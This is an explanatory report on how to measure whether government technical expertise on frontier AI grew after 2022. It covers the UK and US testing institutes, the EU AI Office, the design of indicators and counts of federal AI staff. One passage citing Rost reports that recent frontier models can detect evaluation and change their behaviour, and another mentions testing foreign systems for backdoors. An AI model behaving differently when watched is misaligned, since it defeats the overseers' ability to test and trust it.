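# Measuring whether government technical expertise on AI grew after 2022

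## Where governments stood in 2022 and what they have built since

Since late 2022, governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, staffed them with specialists and written the first rules for the most capable models. But a government can open an office or pass a law without gaining much technical expertise, meaning the ability to understand, test and make sound decisions about AI systems using its own judgement. Most of the evidence on whether that expertise grew comes from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

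Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the frontier was a program that answered questions in text. By 2026 it included agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies train these models by having a computer adjust billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text well, then train them further to shape how they behave. Developers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so even they have to test a new model to find out what it can do.

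An overseer needs people with technical training to interpret test results and run new tests. Companies usually release a model with a technical report full of test scores, and a reader has to know enough to ask whether a score reflects one attempt or the best of fifty, and whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. A low score on a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers prompted it badly and gave up early. Running a new test also requires access to the model, computing power, software that can manage thousands of trials, and someone who knows the biology.

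Simpler systems take less expertise to oversee. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but the method is simple enough that any competent statistician could check it if the maker were forced to disclose it. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and even full access to a model's internals and training logs does not solve that problem. Disclosed documents help only an overseer who can evaluate what they contain. Rost also grades six oversight arrangements and acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgement, but the point about disclosure does not depend on them.

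### The position at the end of 2022

By 2022 the British government had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy for AI. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, it directed existing regulators to govern AI with a light touch at the point of use, and avoided regulating the technology itself. A medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in medicine, and a financial regulator would deal with AI in lending. The plan therefore depended on what those regulators knew. Katherine Holden of techUK, the technology trade association, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that there were more than 95 of them.

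The best single record of how ready British regulators were for AI is the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, published in 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy unit, commissioned the study from the Institute, which is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. A working group of regulators commented throughout. The researchers interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. They also set out to build a survey that could track the AI readiness of every regulator in the country, but no single list of British regulators existed, according to a summary of the report by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The researchers compiled their own list, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, the regulator for people who shoe horses, and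 then piloted the survey.

The researchers asked about the regulation of AI and regulators' own use of it, and found significant gaps in both. Across the system, regulators coordinated poorly and lacked even a common vocabulary, while individual staff needed more knowledge and skill. Interviewees put the most stress on an organisational gap, a lack of what the researchers called "absorptive capacity". This is an organisation's ability to draw on a base of knowledge about AI, work new knowledge into its existing practice and share that knowledge internally. Regulators large and small reported this weakness, and Gilbert + Tobin note that they largely blamed a lack of strong senior leadership. Regulators also had trouble attracting and keeping specialists. Exceptions included the Competition and Markets Authority's data unit, which had built machine-learning tools to spot possible breaches of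 consumer law online.

The interviewees did not want a single AI regulator, or a support unit inside central government that might compromise their independence. The Turing Institute instead proposed a shared hub, hosted by a politically independent centre of excellence in AI, that would train staff, map risks and lend out expertise. The Institute fits that description of the host fairly well, so readers may want to allow for this when weighing how urgent the report makes the need sound.

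A bigger difficulty in measuring change is that the study collected perceptions and did not test anyone or produce scores to compare with later ones. Reported gaps can also grow as expertise improves, because an official who learns more about AI may report a larger gap than one who has never thought about it. The report covers AI across the whole economy, so it is only indirect evidence of whether anyone in government could have examined a frontier model. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* now gives regulators a more systematic way to assess their organisations, at three levels of detail, but it still relies on self-assessment and has no 2022 results for comparison.

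Evidence from 2023 suggests that the general picture was right. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a July briefing from an independent research body, found significant gaps in the country's "diffuse" network of AI regulation. In October Holden told the Lords committee that some regulators were world-leading, while others lacked the capacity to deal with AI or had not yet considered what it meant for them.

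The 2022 baseline for government expertise on frontier AI is close to zero. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency, was still drafting a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the EU was still negotiating its proposed AI Act. A year later, the British technology secretary described her government's new institute as the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). If she was right, no such organisation existed at the end of 2022.

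### Four kinds of public body

Claims about "government expertise" often run together bodies with quite different jobs.

Regulators have legal powers, but some have more than others. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether medical devices may go on sale, and it can require new labels, issue recalls and withdraw an authorisation. It had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, according to Rost. Most of these devices do one narrow job, and the agency's reviewers can still assess them. Florian Ostmann of the Turing Institute told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that only some British regulators could write their own rules, that some had little power to demand information, and that some had to go to court to enforce anything. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute added that very few had the scope to examine AI developers as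 well as the firms using AI. A regulator in that position could hire excellent engineers and still be unable to make a frontier company answer its questions.

An AI safety institute, by contrast, studies and tests advanced AI but usually has no power to make or enforce rules. When the British institute explained its approach to testing in early 2024, techUK (2024) reported that its evaluations were meant as early warnings, not as labels of "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide whether to release a model. Such an institute can influence a company only if its findings are good enough to persuade it.

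Standards bodies write technical specifications, for example on how to measure a system's reliability or document its training. Companies follow them by choice, or because a contract or a law refers to them. One such body, the British Standards Institution, runs an AI Standards Hub with the Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory. NIST does similar work in the United States and also houses the American testing centre, so testers and guideline writers there work in the same agency.

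Finally, many departments use AI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (mentioned in Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*) brings AI into the work of the armed forces. People in such offices may be very good engineers, and some of their knowledge carries over to evaluating AI, because a buyer has to judge a product. NIST lists an agreement under which the American testing centre supports evaluation when federal agencies procure AI. But a government could hire a thousand AI specialists to put chatbots into its offices and still be no better at judging a frontier developer's safety claims.

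### The bodies created since 2022

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models on which others build products. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October, and it was launched on 2 November, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The ministerial foreword to its founding policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and its tasks were to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research and share information.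 Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's research and evaluations moved to the institute, while its work on finding new public-sector uses for AI stayed in the department.

In early 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the new name as a sign of a broader mandate, covering both safety and security. In its announcement, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The abbreviation UK AISI serves for both names. The institute says its purpose is now to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks.

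UK AISI has also moved departments. On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the three-year-old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would lose its functions to other departments. UK AISI went to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's own use of AI. The reorganisation also created a new AI Taskforce to drive overall strategy. This taskforce shares only its name with the one from 2023.

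The American institute has had three names. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, without direct regulatory authority, according to the online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and collaborative research. Since September 2026 the White House has campaigned to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter on the term. After the campaign began, the centre was renamed again, and by early November it was the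 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI (the name used here) works through voluntary agreements. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and helps write voluntary standards. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty that would be unusual for a safety regulator.

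The European Union set up its AI oversight through law. The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the AI Act came into force that August. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act, which lets the Commission demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing them. The office is therefore a regulator with a testing role that most regulators lack.

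Governments also linked these bodies together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. It aims to develop shared methods so that test results from different countries can be compared. The network's name no longer includes "Safety" either, and it now appears in the NIST publications list as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

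### Why the answer is disputed

Governments went from a count of zero in 2022 to two national testing institutes, a European office with legal powers and a network that joins them, which can be cited as evidence that expertise grew. There is also evidence against growth from the same years, much of it American. A federal drive to recruit AI specialists was followed in 2025 by deep cuts in the federal workforce. In April 2026 CAISI's new director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The head of NIST was acting director when the report appeared on 8 November. By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun in August to ask why.

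The silence was either partial or temporary. The NIST list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and draft guidance on measuring how far AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft uses the new "super intelligence" vocabulary, so it dates from after the White House campaign began. CAISI's position is still fragile, since an administration can rename or redirect it at will. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) would legally require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

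In Britain, debate about UK AISI concerns its purpose more than its survival. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping the country in touch with American and Chinese developments, and asks whether such a body is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC News story fear that the centre will soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others expect closeness to the president to bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

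## Deciding what would count as growth in expertise

Nobody can observe government expertise on AI directly, so measuring its growth means choosing an observable indicator of it and comparing the indicator's present level with a baseline, its level at the end of 2022. Indicators can conflict. New institutes suggest that expertise grew, while resignations suggest that it did not. Measurers have to choose the indicator before seeing the figures, because otherwise they can get almost any answer.

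An indicator is valid if its scores reflect the concept it is meant to measure. Political scientists check this partly by asking what an indicator leaves out and what it wrongly includes. A count of officials with "AI" in their job titles misses the virologist who can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and it includes the AI office's press officer. Researchers also check whether separate indicators of the same thing move together. If a body's headcount triples while its test reports get no better, at least one of the two is a poor guide to expertise. An indicator's meaning can also change over time. An official who could explain how a language model works had unusual knowledge in 2022, but by 2026 the same ability was a much weaker sign of expertise.

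Better data will not settle disputes about what technical expertise means. The definition given earlier covers understanding, testing and decision-making. Someone who thinks expertise should also include a feel for ethics will reject any indicator built on that definition, however accurate.

### Whose expertise it is

Expertise varies too much within a government for one score to capture it. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, a paper on how to measure the quality of states, points to the "islands of excellence" in Brazil's government, which a national average would hide. Three researchers dealt with this by measuring more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies separately. Averages are even less suitable for frontier AI, because most of the new expertise is in a few new bodies. It makes more sense to measure each of those bodies and then ask who else in government can use what they know.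 For example, UK AISI's knowledge extends to a financial regulator only if the regulator knows whom to call and can get a prompt answer about a model that banks are adopting.

A body's expertise can belong to one person or to the organisation. The Alan Turing Institute's interviewees had this problem in mind in 2022 when they stressed "absorptive capacity". A practical check is whether a team could repeat last year's evaluation if its leader resigned. The team would need written methods, working test software and people who understand both.

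Governments can also hire expertise when they need it, through advisory panels and contractors. This is often sensible, since few agencies need a full-time specialist in a subject such as nerve agents. But the definition requires a body to use its own judgement, so someone on its permanent staff must be able to write the contractor's brief and recognise poor work. A contractor may also work for the company whose model it is testing. Hired expertise therefore belongs in a separate column, and it counts towards a body's own expertise only if staff can question the advice.

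Some scholars would draw the boundary more widely. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), a common complaint about Fukuyama's approach was that it focused on governments and ignored governance by private actors. That matters for judging how well society as a whole oversees AI, because companies and independent testers hold so much of the knowledge, but whether governments became more expert is a narrower question.

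### Growth compared with what

Suppose an agency examines four of the five major models released in one year, and two years later examines eight of twenty. Its output has doubled, but its coverage has fallen from 80% to 40%. Output measures absolute growth, while coverage is a measure of relative expertise, meaning expertise compared with the work to be done and with the knowledge of the companies overseen.

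Relative expertise can fall even when nobody leaves or forgets anything. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, described how frontier rules around the world had assumed that models improve mainly through larger training runs. Under that assumption, regulators could follow progress by tracking chips and energy, and could concentrate on a few rich companies. But by early 2025 developers were also getting large gains by having models reason at length before answering. An official who had learned in 2023 to judge a model by the size of its training run now knew less of what mattered. Overseers also have more developers to follow. Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier, and by mid-2026, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, frontier development in China had spread beyond one laboratory,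 and assessments put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the best closed American ones.

Both measures are worth reporting, but the baseline for expertise is so close to zero that even the first few competent hires count as absolute growth, and a percentage increase is meaningless. Coverage of new models also started at about zero, so it too must rise at first. Finding out whether governments are keeping up requires a second comparison that starts in 2024, the first full year in which the British and American institutes existed.

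### From money to better decisions

Expertise is one step in a longer process. Governments supply inputs, such as money and staff. The staff carry out activities, such as tests and consultations, which produce outputs, such as rules and published findings. If all goes well, the outcome is that officials, companies and the public make better decisions.

Inputs are the easiest link to count, and they carry some information. Fukuyama notes that central banks in developing countries are far better run than they were before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because their staff are more professional. But he also cites Judith Tendler's study of a poor state in north-east Brazil that governed very well with few resources. A budget shows what a government was willing to spend, but some of the money may be set aside for posts it never fills.

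Counts of activities show that people are working, but an afternoon of typing questions into a chatbot and a three-month study with biologists may each be counted as one evaluation. Outputs such as test reports and rules are more useful because outsiders can inspect them. A competent reader can usually tell from a report's method section or a rule's definitions whether its authors understood the subject, but still has to check whether a contractor or the AI company itself did the technical work.

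Outcomes are poor evidence of expertise, even though they matter most to the public. Fukuyama rejects outcomes such as literacy and health, which he calls "outputs", as a measure of state quality, mainly because too much else affects them. The Coleman Report on American schools found in the 1960s that pupils' results depended far more on family and friends than on what the public sector put in. Similarly, a year without a serious AI incident may be due more to companies' safeguards, or to luck, than to any official. Targets also distort behaviour. If ministers judge an institute by the number of models it tests, it will test many of them superficially, just as schools teach to the test.

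Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, contrast Fukuyama's position with that of Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge governments by what they achieve. Their view is appealing because expertise that never changes a decision is worth little. A workable compromise for AI is to judge rules and findings on their technical quality, since officials largely control that, and to treat real-world harm as something that expertise may help to explain.

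Evidence from late in the chain, up to and including outputs, deserves more weight than evidence from the start. An original and correct finding about a model implies that somebody competent produced it, but an agency can have a large budget and find nothing.

### Why officials learn, and why they leave

Headcounts don't show whether the people hired go on to develop expertise. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models this step mathematically. A legislature decides how much freedom to give an official, and the official decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. The result of a policy is *y = x + ω*, where *x* is the official's choice and *ω* stands for circumstances outside anyone's control. An official who has become an expert learns *ω* before choosing *x*, while other officials have to guess it. The legislature sets a limit *D*, and the official may choose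 any *x* between −*D* and *D*.

In one model of bureaucratic expertise, some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, while the "slackers" care only about material rewards. Much of what they could learn, such as the fine points of an agency's procedures, has little value in other jobs, so an official who may soon be out of a job, or who has no say over policy, gains nothing from learning it. Only zealots develop expertise, and only when officials have both secure jobs and some discretion. No official in the model therefore fits the old ideal of the neutral expert, who masters a subject and has no views about it.

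This result applies to skills that are at least partly specific to public service. Much of the skill in AI testing is portable, and AI companies pay well for it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, extended the model to agencies whose skills command a premium outside. In that version, both types of official invest in expertise, and the slackers then take it to the private sector. They illustrate this with two parts of the US Treasury. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose bank examiners learn skills that banks want, lost 8.7% of its employees, while the office that manages the public debt lost 4.6%. The two offices can differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself. The model also predicts that officials acquire less expertise as political interference increases.

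None of this is evidence about AI institutes, but it suggests recording how long people stay and whether anyone acts on their advice, as well as how many are hired. It is also a reason not to judge a body by its recruits' degrees. *Learning While Governing*, a later book by Gailmard and Patty, challenges the assumption that officials bring their expertise to the job.

### Authority, independence and the use of AI

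Expertise is easy to confuse with the legal power to act, freedom from political pressure, and the use of AI in a government's own work.

If a company refuses to give a skilled institute access to its new model, and the institute has no authority to insist, it might publish no tests that year even though its expertise has not fallen. The record should therefore show a blocked test rather than a failed one. However, the institute's coverage of the frontier has fallen, and if the refusals continue for years, its staff will get out of practice.

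The hard case for independence is a skilled institute that is not allowed to publish, and CAISI's halt to publication in 2026 shows that this can happen. Fukuyama separates actual from potential capacity, noting that the United States showed in the two world wars that it could collect far more in taxes than it chooses to in peacetime. A silent institute may likewise be able to do much more than anyone sees, so outsiders cannot judge its skill from its silence in the short run. Over a longer period, silence may erode skill, if Gailmard and Patty are right that people stop learning when their knowledge has no effect. Fukuyama also argues that more autonomy helps a competent agency and harms an incompetent one, which is a good reason to score independence separately from expertise.

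Using AI is different from having technical expertise in it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) treats the use of AI as a matter of reorganising routines, data and responsibilities, so inventories of government AI systems measure adoption, not expertise. A harder case is a benefits agency whose engineers attack their own chatbot before launch to see whether it will reveal claimants' personal data. The engineers should be counted, though the chatbot should not, because they are practising on a small scale a skill that an overseer needs.

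### Combining the indicators

When a study uses several indicators, its answer can depend on how it combines them. For example, independent reviewers might score a government body from 0 to 10 on each part of the definition.

| | End of 2022 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI systems | 3 | 7 |
| Testing them | 2 | 7 |
| Making decisions about them | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | **2** | **5** |
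| **Weakest link (lowest score)** | **1** | **1** |

The average more than doubles, while the weakest-link rule shows no growth. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is reasonable when the parts can replace one another, but here they can't. Even excellent tests are of little use to a body whose senior officials don't know what to do with the results, so the lowest score better reflects what the body can do.

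The weakest-link rule ignores progress on the other parts, and a single scoring mistake can determine the result. A geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, is a compromise that penalises imbalance. It rises from about 1.8 to 3.7. All three methods look more precise than they are, because reviewers' scores are rough and a step from 1 to 2 may be much bigger than a step from 6 to 7.

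A different rule applies across bodies that share their findings. If one institute can test a model properly and every regulator can use the results, the government's ability to test is about as good as its best body's, and a regulator with no testers does not lower the total. Averaging all the regulators' scores would give a government a lower score for sensibly concentrating its specialists. Publishing the separate scores next to any total is safest. Fukuyama makes a similar point about national indices, warning that a single aggregate can be "inadequate and misleading".

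### What a readiness assessment records

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains the most detailed recent attempt to compare countries' preparations for frontier AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at two Chinese institutions led the writing. They assessed 24 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, on six dimensions. These comprise 22 indicators, based on 130 yes-or-no questions about public evidence up to 31 August 2026.

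For each indicator, the researchers set conditions for five tiers, from S at the top to D, and gave each country the highest tier whose conditions it met, rather than averaging its answers. To reach the top tier for government organisation and resources, for instance, a country needs a permanent body, binding rules on the government's own use of AI, a dedicated budget, a published inspection and evidence that officials acted on its recommendations. A large budget can't make up for a missing inspection. The researchers also chose not to give countries overall scores or rank them.

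Countries did best on institutions. About two-thirds had arrangements rated "relatively stable" (tier S or A) for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had such arrangements for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and about a fifth had them for controlling how AI systems are deployed. This fits the idea that governments found it easier to create institutions than to learn to test models.

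The tiers do not measure levels of government expertise, though. One indicator records whether a country has an AI training programme for civil servants, but not how many officials attended or what they learned. Another records whether a national AI safety institute or an equivalent body exists, regardless of its size. The testing indicator is even less closely related to what officials know. A country qualifies for tier A if "domestic institutions" have published adversarial tests of specific models and evaluations of whole systems or agents, and the evidence can come from companies' own safety documents. A country with a strong AI industry could therefore reach tier A without employing any government testers.

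The assessment also cannot show growth, because it is the first in a planned series, has no 2022 scores, and records enforcement and other actions only from January 2024. The EU is not among the cases, although France, Germany and Italy each get credit for EU regulations that apply to them directly. The World Internet Conference set out to measure "governance readiness", which it defines by publicly verifiable arrangements, and it warns against treating its sample as a ranking of countries' ability. The assessment is careful for that purpose, but it is not a valid measure of government expertise because it leaves out skill and counts the work of companies.

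Prabhakar and colleagues also state the limits of their framework, which compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. They score what each set of policies provides on paper but do not estimate how well the policies are enforced. Two of their practices are still worth adopting. They assess legal force separately from resources and implementation, and they record where they searched, what they failed to find and the date they stopped.

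### A rule fixed in advance

A researcher can now write down what evidence would change the conclusion before looking at the data. The table separates three claims because the first could easily be true of a government when the other two are false.

| Claim | Findings that would support it | Findings that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A body gained some expertise after 2022 | Its staff produced technically sound work of a kind that nobody there could do in 2022, and the body repeated or extended that work at least a year later | Money and posts increased, but reviewers find the work no better than in 2022, or the ability left with the people who had it |
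| It became more expert overall | Understanding, testing and decision-making all rose above their 2022 levels | At least one of the three stayed at its 2022 level |
| It kept pace with the frontier after 2024 | It examined a steady or rising share of major new models in similar depth, and could check companies' statements at least as well as before | The share or the depth fell, or officials relied more heavily on what companies told them |

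The middle column leaves out inputs such as hiring and spending. These help explain a result, but on their own they show only that a government tried. The rule applies to each body separately, and a claim about a whole government also needs evidence that other departments use what the specialist body knows.

Attribution needs a stricter standard, because expertise can grow for reasons that have little to do with institutes or recruitment drives. Companies may disclose more, free testing software may improve, and officials may use AI models to write and run tests that were once beyond them, which counts as a gain in expertise only if they can check the results. A measurer should be able to trace the work to the people or equipment that a policy paid for before crediting that policy. Comparing a regulator that received specialists with a similar one that did not would be better still. Crediting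 expertise with a better outcome should also require a record that a finding changed something, such as the date of a model's release or the wording of a rule.

Missing data should never count as zero. The researchers for the World Internet Conference recorded "No" when they found no evidence, but they warn that an arrangement may still exist. A measurer should note whether nobody collected the figure, somebody withheld it or a search failed to find it, and then work out the verdict using both the worst and the best plausible values. Suppose a body has clearly improved in understanding and decision-making, but its tests are secret. It became more expert overall on the best assumption but not on the worst, so the verdict has to be "undetermined". If its decision-making had stayed at the 2022 level, the claim that it became more expert overall would fail whatever the secret tests contained.

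## Counting AI specialists across government

The United States publishes enough personnel data for outsiders to try to count the AI specialists in ordinary departments. The number probably rose until the start of 2025 and then fell. The data are too rough to show whether it is now higher or lower than at the end of 2022.

Congress tried to get an official count through the AI in Government Act of 2020, which assigned the work to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, written by Hinton for OPM, lists the Act's requirements. OPM had to estimate the number of AI employees in each agency, forecast how many each would need in two and five years, identify the skills involved, and create or update an "occupational series" for AI work, which is the job category used to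 classify employees in personnel records.

The estimates were overdue by February 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024). OPM rejected a single AI occupational series as "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions", although GAO, Congress's audit office, had recommended establishing or updating one. Around the end of 2024, OPM reported that most agencies were still identifying the AI specialists they already employed.

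AI specialists are scattered through government records. The Office of Personnel Management found AI work in nearly 30 occupational series, according to Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* (2024). Counting them requires combining several kinds of records, each with its own gaps.

| Record | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job listings | Openings that agencies advertised | Cancelled or unfilled posts, extra hires from one listing, jobs filled without a listing |
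| Hiring reports | People whom agencies say they recruited | Recruits who have since left, and often the split between technical and other jobs |
| Personnel records | Staff in post, by occupation | AI work inside general occupations, contractors, the military, intelligence agencies |
| Professional profiles | Skills that people list online | People without a profile, and whether the skills are real |
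| Departure records | People who left, by occupation | Whether they worked on AI, and exits not yet processed |

### A starting figure for 2023

The best baseline comes from a National Science Foundation report to Congress (NSF, 2024), which used data from before the Biden administration's hiring drive. For each occupation, NSF multiplied the number of federal employees by the share of the occupation's recent job listings that contained an AI term, such as "machine learning" or "neural network". For example, the government had 9,957 computer scientists, and about 11% of listings for computer scientists mentioned AI, so NSF counted 1,072 of them as AI workers. Across all occupations, this method gave 7,434 civilian AI workers in March 2023, three months after the baseline date.

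The estimate could be too high because demand for AI skills was rising, so new listings probably mentioned AI more often than existing staff worked on it. It could also be too low, since some listings may have described AI work without using any of the terms.

The definition affects the count more than either error does. When NSF added data-related terms to its search, the civilian total rose from 7,434 to 28,595, and adding software and computing terms raised it to 62,734. A government that used the narrowest definition one year and the broadest the next could report eightfold growth even if its workforce hadn't changed.

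Even the narrow definition includes many people who could not examine a frontier model. In a separate set of federal AI job listings, the ten most common titles among jobs requiring a bachelor's degree included medical imaging scientists and photogrammetrists, who take measurements from photographs. The 7,434 figure is better understood as a count of people who use or build AI of any kind.

NSF also examined online professional profiles collected by Lightcast, a labour-market data company. Most federal workers who listed AI skills had at least a bachelor's degree, often in engineering or computing. The profiles are less useful for measuring growth than for describing staff, because the number of profiles listing AI skills can rise when existing employees add "AI" to theirs.

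Official job categories can mislead in a similar way. NSF reported 322 federal employees in the data science series in March 2023. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Diana Gehlhaus, a former adviser in the Pentagon's AI office, cited an official figure of about 700 for February 2024. The number apparently doubled in eleven months, but the series was new, and agencies may have moved existing staff into it from older categories. A researcher would have to check how many of the additional data scientists had held another federal job the year before.

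### What job listings show

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides the longest series of job listings. Its researcher downloaded more than 165,000 listings posted between January 2016 and 10 March 2026 on USAJobs, the government's recruitment site. The listings covered seven occupations where AI specialists were most likely to work, including computer science, statistics and IT management. To remove non-technical and routine IT jobs, the researcher asked a language model to draft a dictionary of technical keywords, then corrected it by hand. That left about 56,000 technical listings, of which about 1,600, or just under 3%, explicitly mentioned AI.

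AI listings rose from none in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024. The increase from 2021 to 2024 was 73%, though Brookings describes it as nearly a doubling. Some of that growth may predate ChatGPT, because the period starts a year before the 2022 baseline.

In 2024 AI jobs made up about 8% of technical listings, which implies roughly 4,000 technical listings that year, compared with an average of about 5,500 since 2016. The AI share therefore rose partly because agencies advertised fewer technical jobs of other kinds.

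From the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies posted 160 listings for full-time jobs that required AI expertise, or about 11 a month, compared with 26 a month in 2024. The drop may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figure may include jobs that were not full-time.

NSF found about 1,000 AI listings a year in USAJobs records for 2022 and 2023, more than three times the 318 that Brookings found for 2024. NSF searched every occupation, and its 22 search terms included older ones such as "expert system". Neither figure is the true number of AI jobs. Measuring a trend requires applying the same filter to every year, so joining NSF's figures to Brookings' would falsely show a steep decline.

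Listings are also a poor guide to how many people were hired. Agencies cancelled about 10% of the AI listings in NSF's sample, sometimes because they had changed their minds or filled the job another way. A single listing can also produce several hires.

### The hiring drive of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI began a government-wide "AI talent surge". The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives the early results. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly. Three central programmes that lend technologists to other agencies had hired another 22 and planned to add 72 by the end of August. Agencies planned more than 500 further hires between September 2024 and September 2025.

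The task force also wrote that the central programmes were on track to bring in 94 people by the summer. That number includes the 22 who had already started, although Federal News Network described all 94 as expected to join. Adding the 94 to the hires already made would count those 22 people twice.

The task force's figure of 500 excludes the Defense Department, which aimed to hire more than 2,500 people by the end of the 2024 financial year and over 9,000 by the end of the next. Including the department would make the hiring drive look many times larger based only on a target.

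Job applications are also a poor substitute for hires as a measure. Applications for AI jobs at the US Digital Service, a White House technology team, rose by 2,325%, but the service had made only one AI hire by the end of March.

The hires also included people who were not AI specialists, because the task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles. That label covers engineers and data scientists, but also product managers, civil rights lawyers and technical recruiters. Most people in those last three jobs could not test a model, though they may be essential to a project. The task force separated AI specialists from people in AI-enabling roles only for two fellowship programmes, whose planned intake for 2024 included 35 of the former and 51 of the latter. If all the hiring had the same mix, about 70 of the first 172 recruits were AI specialists.

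Gehlhaus put the number of "AI experts" hired at over 200 in a commentary published around the start of 2025. That figure is a minimum and may not cover exactly the same jobs as the planned 500 hires, but it does not suggest that those hires were being made quickly. The Trump administration then froze most federal hiring in January 2025, eight months before the end of the period for the 500 hires. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, had warned in a comment quoted by Stanford Law School that the surge could turn into a "talent blip" without a forecast and an occupational series for AI.

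### The departures of 2025

Between 20 January and the end of 2025, 19,519 federal technology workers left their jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired only about 2,300 people in the same period. The figures cover IT management, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications. Most of the people who left probably did not work on AI, since NSF had classed only about 1.4% of IT managers as AI workers.

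Alms (2025), citing TIME magazine, reported that the government had lost AI experts recruited during the Biden drive, and Axios' *Cuts drain federal government of technical expertise* (2025) listed AI experts among the specialists lost by February 2025. Neither gives a number. In January 2026 the Partnership for Public Service was still urging Congress, in *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026), to ask agencies how the departures had affected their technical staff.

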